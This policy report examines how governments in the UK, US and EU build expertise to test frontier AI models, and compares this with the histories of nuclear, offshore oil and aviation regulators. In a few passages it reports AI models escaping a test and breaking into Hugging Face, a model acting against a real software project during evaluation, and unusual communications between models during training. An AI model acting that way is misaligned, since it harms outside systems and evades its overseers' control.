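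Testing powerful models has its own dangers. In July 2026, a model that AISI was evaluating acted against a real software project, although AISI found no resulting harm.

### Trust or compulsion

Defenders of the voluntary system argue that trust gives AISI deeper access than a legal order would. Developers let AISI switch off filters and have allowed it to test the monitoring systems they use in-house. They also fix the weaknesses it finds. A legally compelled company might hand over only the model, and its lawyers might dispute every request, which could take longer than the few days AISI needed for Mythos Preview.

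This is a good argument for keeping the cooperation, but a weaker one against having a legal power in reserve. Companies that cooperate now could continue, and the power would matter when one refused. The government itself once promised to give AISI a legal basis to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

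According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026), De Zoete told MPs on 13 October that AISI does not certify models or approve their release, and cannot stop a company from releasing one it considers dangerous. At the same hearing, OpenAI's representative said the company could pause or withhold a model it controlled after a serious warning, and Anthropic's said it would withdraw one if a British agency gave convincing evidence of danger. But the companies cannot always shut down a model that runs on somebody else's computers, as TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* notes.

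Byrne's committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that "voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access". It called for a legal power to obtain models and for a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could delay or prohibit their release. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable and AISI would supply the technical evidence, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Keeping the regulator separate might preserve some of developers' trust in AISI, but they may still share less with it once they know its findings could lead the regulator to block a model.

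A British law would not settle a dispute like the one in September. Parliament could forbid a company from selling an untested model in Britain, but the White House could still tell the company not to give the model to AISI. The company would then probably keep the model out of Britain, and AISI still could not test it.

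## Does good information need legal powers? The United States and the European Union

AISI has skilled testers but no legal right to access a model. The United States has a smaller testing centre in the same position, and in 2026 the US government made its biggest decisions about AI with little regard for the centre's findings. The European Union's AI Act gives officials the legal powers that AISI and the US centre lack. They can demand access to a model, test it and fine a developer that refuses, but the EU is still recruiting the people who would do the testing.

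### A small centre in the Commerce Department

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. An executive order that October imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* recounts. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

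CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Transformer reports that CAISI's staff are widely thought to include some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, among them Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. But neither the companies nor the rest of the federal government is legally required to act on CAISI's findings.

CAISI received $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brought its total for 2026 to about $15 million. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISI's budget before the loan at about an eighth of AISI's, which implies that Britain spends around $80 million a year on AISI. Michael Kratsios,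 the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that CAISI needed more money to compete with private employers. He wants it to recruit experts for temporary "tours of duty".

The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took the job, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since.

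### The June executive order

In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws alarmed officials. On 2 June, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", but it also asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models early.

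The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that a developer can ask whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The government may therefore have more than 30 days before general release if the developer gives partners access before the public. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, but Trump called off the signing in May, fearing the order would hold back American companies, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The final order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval.

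A classified test determines which models the framework covers. NIST helps build the test, but the National Security Agency sets the threshold in consultation with the National Cyber Director and the federal cybersecurity agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Some officials complained that the order assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing.

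The following week it emerged that administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that CAISI continued testing models for internal use. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and CAISI was still not publishing them in November.

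The White House finished the framework by its August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It then declined to publish the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the companies that attended a White House meeting accepted this arrangement, but the public and much of the industry could not find out which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train models to pass. Hiding the framework itself is harder to justify, because when a model skips the review, outsiders cannot tell whether it fell below the threshold or its developer declined to take part.

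### The decisions on Mythos and Fable

CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's technology days before the June order that cut off foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fall reportedly also received a briefing on the technology's capabilities. But Transformer found that these evaluations had little influence on the decision. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but the outcome depended on a contest among people close to the president, including David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. Fall later held technical meetings with Anthropic, while Bessent and Wiles pressed the department to restore access. CAISI also played only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

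A legal role for CAISI might have forced the decision-makers to consider its results. But AISI has no regulatory powers either, and it has more influence in its own government. The release documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding vulnerabilities but list none found by CAISI. AISI's larger budget may explain part of the difference, so more money might help CAISI even without new powers.

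### Closer to the president

In autumn 2026 the administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 12 October CNA published a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. By November, according to AP, CAISSI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

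A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. Supporters told AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The Mythos decision supports their case, because the people who made it had access to the president and CAISI did not. In Britain, AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister.

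Critics fear that political staff could change or soften findings to please the industry. AISI is also close to its government, but it publishes much of its work, so outsiders can compare ministers' claims with the test results. They cannot do this with CAISSI, so if the White House ignored a warning from its testers, the public might never learn about the warning. This secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether the move has increased the centre's influence.

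Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The June order does concentrate on hacking, and a model that passes a hacking test could still be dangerous in other ways.

### What the EU can demand

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. All developers of these models must keep technical documents and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", a category the Act defines partly by training computation, must also test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

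*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity. The AI Office can first demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can then test the model itself (European Commission, *Article 92*). Finally, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or, in an extreme case, withdraw the model from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). The same maximum applies to a developer that refuses access or gives misleading answers. Christoph calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

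The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off any logs of what the testers do, which makes it harder for the company to learn the test questions and train its next model to answer them. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening a full case if there is initial evidence of a breach.

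A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus has changed the Act's timetable, but not the dates for these powers. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the package postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also extended the AI Office's supervision to AI products that a developer builds on its own model and to AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

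### The people to use those powers

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Its AI safety team had 38 people and its regulation and compliance team had 34.

The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that about 40 new positions should go to these two teams, which would bring them to roughly 110 people. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

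A scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a chief scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, also help the office. The panel can send the office a formal alert about a systemic risk, which may lead to a test. But in September 2026, a month after gaining the power to test models, the Commission was still building secure facilities for this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

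The Commission can order a developer to hand over a model, but someone also has to work out what to look for. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies evaluations, told AP that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) act in the real world. For example, a test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

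### The first requests

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The figure of 30, which many reports mention, mainly measures copyright enforcement.

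The Commission was still reviewing the replies on 11 October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). By early December there was no public sign that it had fined a developer or ordered one to hand over a model under these powers. But four months is a short time for enforcement. When the EU began enforcing its rules for large online platforms, it opened formal cases within months but imposed no fines in those cases during the first year.

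Companies' answers to the Commission may already be more reliable than voluntary ones, since a company can face a fine for misleading it. But how well that threat works depends on the Commission's ability to spot false answers.

Fining an American company also has political consequences. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in July, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission could have enough evidence to penalise a developer and still decide that the penalty was not worth a trade dispute.

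### Models that are not on the market

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. Yet a headline linked from Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* indicates that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notice arrived after the post.

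The attack also exposed a possible gap in the law. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. It argues that the Act's safety duties may not have applied to the escaped models because they were still in internal testing. Lawyers could dispute this, and the Commission says its rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If the narrow reading is right, though, the AI Office could demand employee-level access to a model that millions of people already use but not to a more capable one inside the company.

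A developer could respond to an EU law, as to a British one, by keeping a model out of the market, or the White House could tell the developer to withhold the model from testers. Staying out of the EU would cost a developer more than staying out of Britain, because the EU market is larger.

### What the American bills would add

The most modest of the pending US bills, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. The bill would make it harder for a president to close the centre or change its purpose, but it would not oblige developers to cooperate. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount and then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew the right figure. Transformer blames a House rule that capped the sum at $20 million.

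Three proposals before Congress in early December 2026 were more ambitious. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model, so developers could not opt out of review. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways. It could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

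Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. That would give the government time to hire, but at the pace AISI measured in February 2026, models would be able to complete hacking tasks about 14 times as long by then. The new staff would need to prepare for models far more capable than those that prompted the law.

Even when a test is compulsory, its thoroughness depends on the tester's capacity. Suppose that testing one model properly takes ten people three weeks, and that the regulator has 30 such people. It could test three models at once. Anthropic and OpenAI launched three between them on 22 September 2026 alone. Another developer ready to launch that week would have to wait, or the regulator would have to approve its model after a superficial test.

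The wording of the law determines who suffers from a shortage of testers. If a developer needs approval before release, the shortage delays its product, so it has a reason to lobby for a better-funded regulator, or for repeal. Under OpenAI's proposal for CAISI, a developer could release its model if the testers missed their deadline, and the public would bear the risk instead. A legislature could require approval and let the regulator charge developers for testing, so that the regulator's income would at least grow with the number of models.

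### Borrowing experts

Governments could also rely on outside specialists who already have access to developers' models. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of the nonprofit METR much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

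OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. They can publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is useful, but bank examiners work for a public authority and a bank cannot remove them. AP notes that AI developers can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them. This gives a company some influence even over an assessor it doesn't pay, because the assessor cannot work without access. Any redactions could also leave the government knowing less than the assessor. A law could address both problems by protecting assessors' access and giving officials the unredacted reports.

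Embedded assessors can still learn things that a government tester with only the finished model would miss, because they can ask staff what they noticed during training. According to Huxiu, safety experts who investigated the Hugging Face attack found that OpenAI's team had seen unusual communications between models in May and let training continue. Testing the released model alone would probably not have revealed this.

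Another proposal, the draft Great American AI Act by Obernolte and Trahan, would have CAISI license and oversee private organisations that audit frontier models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. They would presumably choose and pay the auditor, as companies do with their financial auditors, so an auditor would have a commercial reason to be lenient. As with Dean Ball's proposal, a competent public office would have to remove bad auditors. The companies that signed September's White House accord have also promised to work with "independent auditors", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The administration has not said how it will check that they do.

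In the EU, the outside expert answers to the regulator. The Commission appoints the expert to test the model on its behalf, though the developer can object that the expert is not independent. Before making the appointment, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the two have had a contract at any time in at least the previous 12 months.

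That rule protects the Commission from biased advice, but it could also exclude much of the help it needs. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Several of the best known now have agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic, and METR has arrangements with both. The Commission could still appoint them, because the rule requires it to consider such ties but does not ban them. Otherwise it will have to train more of its own people.

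## How regulators of nuclear power, offshore oil and aviation gained expertise

Regulators of nuclear power, offshore oil and aviation also needed experts who did not depend on the companies. Governments wrote binding rules for these industries while still looking for such experts. Serious accidents later showed how much each regulator could check for itself.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

In the early 1950s the US government knew more about nuclear reactors than any American company, because a 1946 law had given it a near monopoly on the technology. Congress opened nuclear power to private firms in 1954. It told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also ran the nuclear weapons programme, both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it.

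The AEC's staff still had little information about how radiation affected reactor materials or how long steel would last under stress inside a reactor (Walker and Wellock, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, 2010). Designs also varied too much for a universal standard, so the staff judged each application separately. A committee of part-time outside experts gave a second opinion.

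In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The outside experts reported that there was too little information to be confident it could run there safely. The AEC's chairman had already accepted an invitation to the groundbreaking ceremony. The commissioners approved construction three to one, on condition that the companies settle the safety questions before starting the reactor. They refused to give Michigan's governor a copy of the experts' report. Ten years later a loose metal plate blocked the reactor's coolant and some of the fuel melted, although nobody was hurt.

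Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The AEC is an unusual example because Congress had told it to promote the industry from the start. After the Detroit dispute, congressional staff considered a separate regulator but advised against it, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work. Congress instead gave the outside committee a permanent legal basis and made its reports on licence applications public.

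Orders for reactors then grew much faster than the AEC's staff. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff increased by about 50% and its caseload by about 600%, so each person had almost five times as much work. Many of the new reactors were designed to produce 800 to 1,100 megawatts, when nobody had experience of running one above about 200.

In a large reactor, a melting core might break through the containment building, the last barrier between the fuel and the public. Safety therefore depended on emergency cooling systems that engineers had barely tested. In 1970 and 1971, researchers for the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in Idaho tried one on a model core nine inches long. Steam pressure blocked the cooling water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the test did not prove that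 the systems would fail. But it was the kind of independent finding that a regulator needs, and the AEC tried to keep it from the public and even from the congressional committee that supervised the agency, because publicity could have slowed the growth of nuclear power.

The AEC lost its credibility because of such episodes, and in October 1974 President Ford signed a law that broke it up (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). One new agency took over energy research and development, and the other, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), became the safety regulator. Safety was not the only motive, since President Nixon had asked for a new agency during the energy crisis partly to speed up licensing.

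Congress also gave the NRC its own Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research under *42 USC 5845*. The same section requires other agencies to give the NRC information and physical access to their facilities, to help it acquire "the expertise necessary" for its work. The new regulator could therefore use national laboratories that it could not have afforded to build. Congress could give an AI regulator similar access to the government's supercomputers.

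### Putting a number on a meltdown

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inherited an unfinished study of how likely a nuclear disaster was. The Atomic Energy Commission had commissioned it in 1972, largely for public relations, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021). A 1957 government report had estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people, and officials wanted to show how improbable such an accident was.

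Earlier attempts to estimate the probability of a major reactor accident had failed. In the 1960s one contractor could say only that such an accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. Another estimate put the probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion a year. General Electric claimed that the odds of a reactor failing to shut down in an emergency were less than one in 400 trillion, while the AEC's staff thought shutdown systems would fail about once in every 1,000 attempts.

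By the mid-1970s, American commercial reactors of the main types had run for a combined period of about 200 years without a meltdown. Like Challenger's nine safe flights, that record was too short to rule out a serious danger.

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study with Saul Levine of the AEC. They broke the unlikely event of a core melting into smaller failures that engineers had seen more often. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches each time a safety system works or doesn't. A fault tree works backwards from a system's failure to the broken valves, lost power supplies or human mistakes that could cause it. To use invented figures, if a pipe burst once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling failed one time in 100, the core would melt once in 100,000 years. The study combined thousands of such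 paths.

This multiplication works only if one failure does not make the other more likely. In the example, if a fire that disables both the normal and emergency cooling happens once in 10,000 years, the meltdown rate is 11 times as high. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a lit candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation on electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor.

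The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, took about 60 people three years and some $4 million. It estimated the chance of a meltdown at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 a year for the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by 1980. The estimate shocked people who had assumed one in a million. They were just as surprised that small leaks, human error and failures with a common cause mattered more than the giant pipe break that regulators had worried about.

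The summary was more reassuring. It predicted that most meltdowns would kill nobody outside the plant, and put a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion a year. It compared these figures with the much better known risks of fires and plane crashes. Rasmussen's team left it to a "broader segment of society" to judge what risk was acceptable.

The Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff reviewed a draft of the Reactor Safety Study. In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, Muntzing told Rasmussen that the staff found some of it optimistic but were in "substantial agreement" that the risk was very low. Outside critics were much harsher, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead an independent review.

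The review, published in September 1978, praised the method but found that the study had "greatly understated" its margins of error. The data were thin, and nobody knew how to calculate the effect of failures with a common cause. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that his group had no reason to think Rasmussen's estimate was too high or too low.

Six years of work had given the NRC a good list of safety concerns, but in January 1979 it withdrew its endorsement of the summary and told Congress that it no longer considered the overall estimate reliable. Hendrie (1979), then the NRC's chairman, enclosed new instructions that let staff use the method to compare designs and find weak points, but not make the study's probabilities the main basis for a decision.

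### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The control panel did not make the problem clear, and the operators reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment held, and very little radioactivity escaped.

The accident was a small leak made much worse by human error, which the study had warned about. The NRC had paid for the study but made little use of this important insight, and its rules still concentrated on large pipe breaks. After the Lewis review, the commissioners had told staff to be cautious with risk assessment, and one official recalled "a chilling effect", according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011).

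Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, as Walker and Wellock point out, but nobody had put the reports together. The NRC responded by opening an office to analyse them. It stationed at least two inspectors at each site, tightened operator training and testing, and paid more attention to control room design. It also stopped issuing new operating licences for almost a year.

A regulator can lose expertise after building it. Congress increased the NRC's budget by two-thirds in the early 2000s to prepare for a wave of new reactors, and the agency cut back when the wave never came, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026). The NRC's separation from the industry's promoters also did not protect it from the president. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to rewrite all its regulations within 18 months. In June he dismissed one of its commissioners, the first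 such dismissal in the agency's history, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*.

### Piper Alpha and the safety case

The drilling rig Sea Gem collapsed in the North Sea in December 1965, killing 13 men. The accident led Britain's Parliament to pass a law on the safety of offshore installations in 1971. The Department of Energy, which also wanted the oil produced quickly, later took charge of enforcing it. The department had a small team of inspectors and relied on private bodies such as Lloyd's Register to certify that platforms were sound. In 1980 a government committee recommended leaving enforcement with the department, although two trade unionists on the committee disagreed.

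An explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform on the night of 6 July 1988 killed 167 men. Workers had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance, and gas leaked and exploded. Neighbouring platforms kept producing, and gas from the connecting pipelines fed the fire.

An inspector from Britain's Department of Energy visited the Piper Alpha oil platform the month before it exploded in 1988 and found nothing seriously wrong. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that the department's inspections were "superficial to the point of being of little use". An inspector could see whether equipment was in place, but the fatal weakness was in how one shift told the next about unfinished work.

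The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. In 1991 it moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, which had no responsibility for oil production and already had experience with hazardous plants on land. New regulations in 1992 required a safety case for every installation, in which the operator identifies the accidents that could kill many people, explains how it prevents them, and argues that it has reduced the remaining risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The operator must also show that workers would have somewhere to shelter until they could escape. The installation cannot operate until the regulator has examined and accepted the case. Inspectors then check that the operator does what it promised.

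Requiring a safety case puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows its plant best. The regulator can start with the company's analysis and look for gaps, rather than having to foresee every danger itself in order to write detailed rules. The approach could suit frontier AI, because a developer could adapt its argument to each new model without waiting for legislators to change the rules.

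A regulator has to be good enough to find the flaws in a safety case. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Its manufacturer had prepared a safety case, and an outside adviser had checked it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the work was full of errors and had missed the danger of fuel reaching a very hot pipe. The people involved had assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

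### Deepwater Horizon

The United States did not follow Britain's example. Its offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service, relied on detailed technical rules and also collected billions of dollars a year in oil and gas revenue for the government. In the 1990s it considered requiring companies to have a safety management system, but left this voluntary.

On 20 April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and began the largest marine oil spill in American history. Shortly before, the crew had lowered the pressure in the well to see whether oil and gas would leak in, and they misread the result. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster reported in *Deep Water* (2011) that federal rules did not require this test or explain how to interpret it. It also found that the regulator's staff lacked the training and experience to oversee deepwater drilling,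 and that the agency's resources had not kept up as the industry moved into deep water.

There were also too few inspectors. An Interior Department review in 2010 found one for every 54 offshore facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, compared with one for every five off the Pacific coast. Some inspectors were too close to the companies they inspected. The department's inspector general found that one had carried out four inspections of a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it. More training would not have prevented this familiar form of regulatory capture, although better pay might have helped.

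Between 2004 and 2009, according to the commission, offshore workers in American waters died on the job at more than four times the rate per hour worked of those in European waters. Many of the same companies operated in both places. The safety case may explain part of the difference, as may other differences in regulation and working practices. By October 2011 the American government had split the agency so that the officials responsible for safety no longer collected the revenue. Britain had learned to separate these roles 20 years earlier, and Cullen's report was available to the American government.

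### Letting the manufacturer certify its own aircraft

American aviation had a better start, with binding rules and public expertise developing together. Airlines and manufacturers wanted federal rules because crashes frightened customers away, and Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926. By then, a government research committee had been studying flight since 1915 and had its own wind tunnels. The Commerce Department issued its first regulations within months of the Act and approved its first aircraft design in March 1927.

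The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough people to check every part of every aircraft, so for decades it has authorised manufacturers' employees to do some of the work on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, but under a system adopted in 2005, approved companies could choose them. By the late 2010s about 1,500 people at Boeing worked under this arrangement, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification itself.

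Boeing's 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail's stabiliser each time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA staff who decided what training pilots needed did not know about the change. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

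A review panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plan for certifying it was adequate. Delegation can work if the regulator keeps the riskiest parts for itself, but it has to know which parts those are, and the FAA depended on what Boeing told it. The House transportation committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

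After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

Foreign regulators had largely accepted the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did, and the European regulator did its own review and test flights before allowing it to fly again. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the employees whom manufacturers choose to act on the agency's behalf, and allowed it to fine managers who pressure them. The US government has no comparable authority over the outside assessors now working inside some AI developers.

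### Did expertise come first?

All of these governments made binding rules before they understood the technology. The AEC knew the most at the beginning, but it still approved a reactor that its advisers doubted. The early rules were useful nonetheless, because licensing forced companies to describe their designs and inspections gave officials practice. This supports the argument that legal duties help to produce evidence.

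Regulators usually became able to challenge companies only after a fatal accident or, in the case of Three Mile Island, a frightening and very expensive one. The break-up of the US Atomic Energy Commission is a partial exception, because it followed years of public controversy rather than a major accident at a commercial plant. This record probably makes regulation look worse than it is, because accidents that good inspectors prevented do not lead to public inquiries.

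Governments repeatedly decided that the same body should not both promote an industry and regulate it. The United States did this for nuclear power in 1974 and offshore oil after 2010, and Britain did it for offshore oil in 1991. Congress also removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's duties in 1996, more than 20 years before the MAX crashes, so separation alone is not enough. Separation is still relevant to AI because both the US testing centre and AISI belong to departments that want their national AI industries to grow.

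### Where the comparison with AI fails

Britain took more than seven years after Piper Alpha to hold an inquiry, write the regulations and finish assessing safety cases for existing platforms. Platforms change slowly enough for that work to remain useful. But frontier AI developers replace their leading models every few months, so a regulator that learned at the same speed would be writing rules for models no longer in use. The AEC fell behind when reactors grew about fivefold in size, and AISI's estimate in early 2026 implied that the length of hacking task a model could complete was growing more than fivefold a year.

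The small number of frontier developers should make supervision easier. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at dozens of sites, and an AI regulator could cover every leading American developer with a much smaller team. But these companies also employ most of the people who understand the technology, and each one that refuses to cooperate leaves a large gap in the regulator's knowledge.

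The lack of comparable failure data for AI is a more serious problem. The FAA could estimate future crashes because it knew how many aircraft were flying and how often sensors failed. Rasmussen had no meltdowns to count, but he had failure rates for pumps and valves. An AI model has no comparable parts, and the next model may fail in different ways. Rasmussen's method also treats most failures as accidents, whereas someone trying to misuse a model will look for the weakest safeguard and share the technique once it works. Multiplying the chances that separate safeguards fail could therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

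Regulators in the older industries could also shut the hazard down. They grounded the 737 MAX within days because they knew where every aircraft was. Nobody could shut down every copy of an AI model whose weights had leaked. Radiation, like a leaked model, can cross borders. Walker and Wellock note that radioactive iodine levels around Three Mile Island were three times as high after the 1986 Chernobyl explosion in the Soviet Union as after the plant's own accident. But the Chernobyl fallout weakened as it spread, which a copied model does not.

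## Shared expertise for countries without frontier developers

A leaked or misused model can do damage in countries where no company could have trained it. Kenya has no frontier developer, but someone could use a frontier model to attack the software that its banks and hospitals use. If Kenya joined a treaty that barred the release of any model that failed a safety test, its officials would want to know whether the test measured anything important and whether each new model had really passed. Without their own testers, they would have to take the word of a developer or a foreign government.

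They would also negotiate at a disadvantage, because they could not tell whether a proposed threshold was too weak to protect Kenyans or so strict that it would deprive them of useful tools. Yet the other parties would want Kenya to join, since a developer facing limits at home could look for data centres in countries outside the treaty. Governments are trying to build the missing expertise by testing models together, sharing findings with allies, commissioning scientific assessments and promising money to poorer states.

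### Testing together

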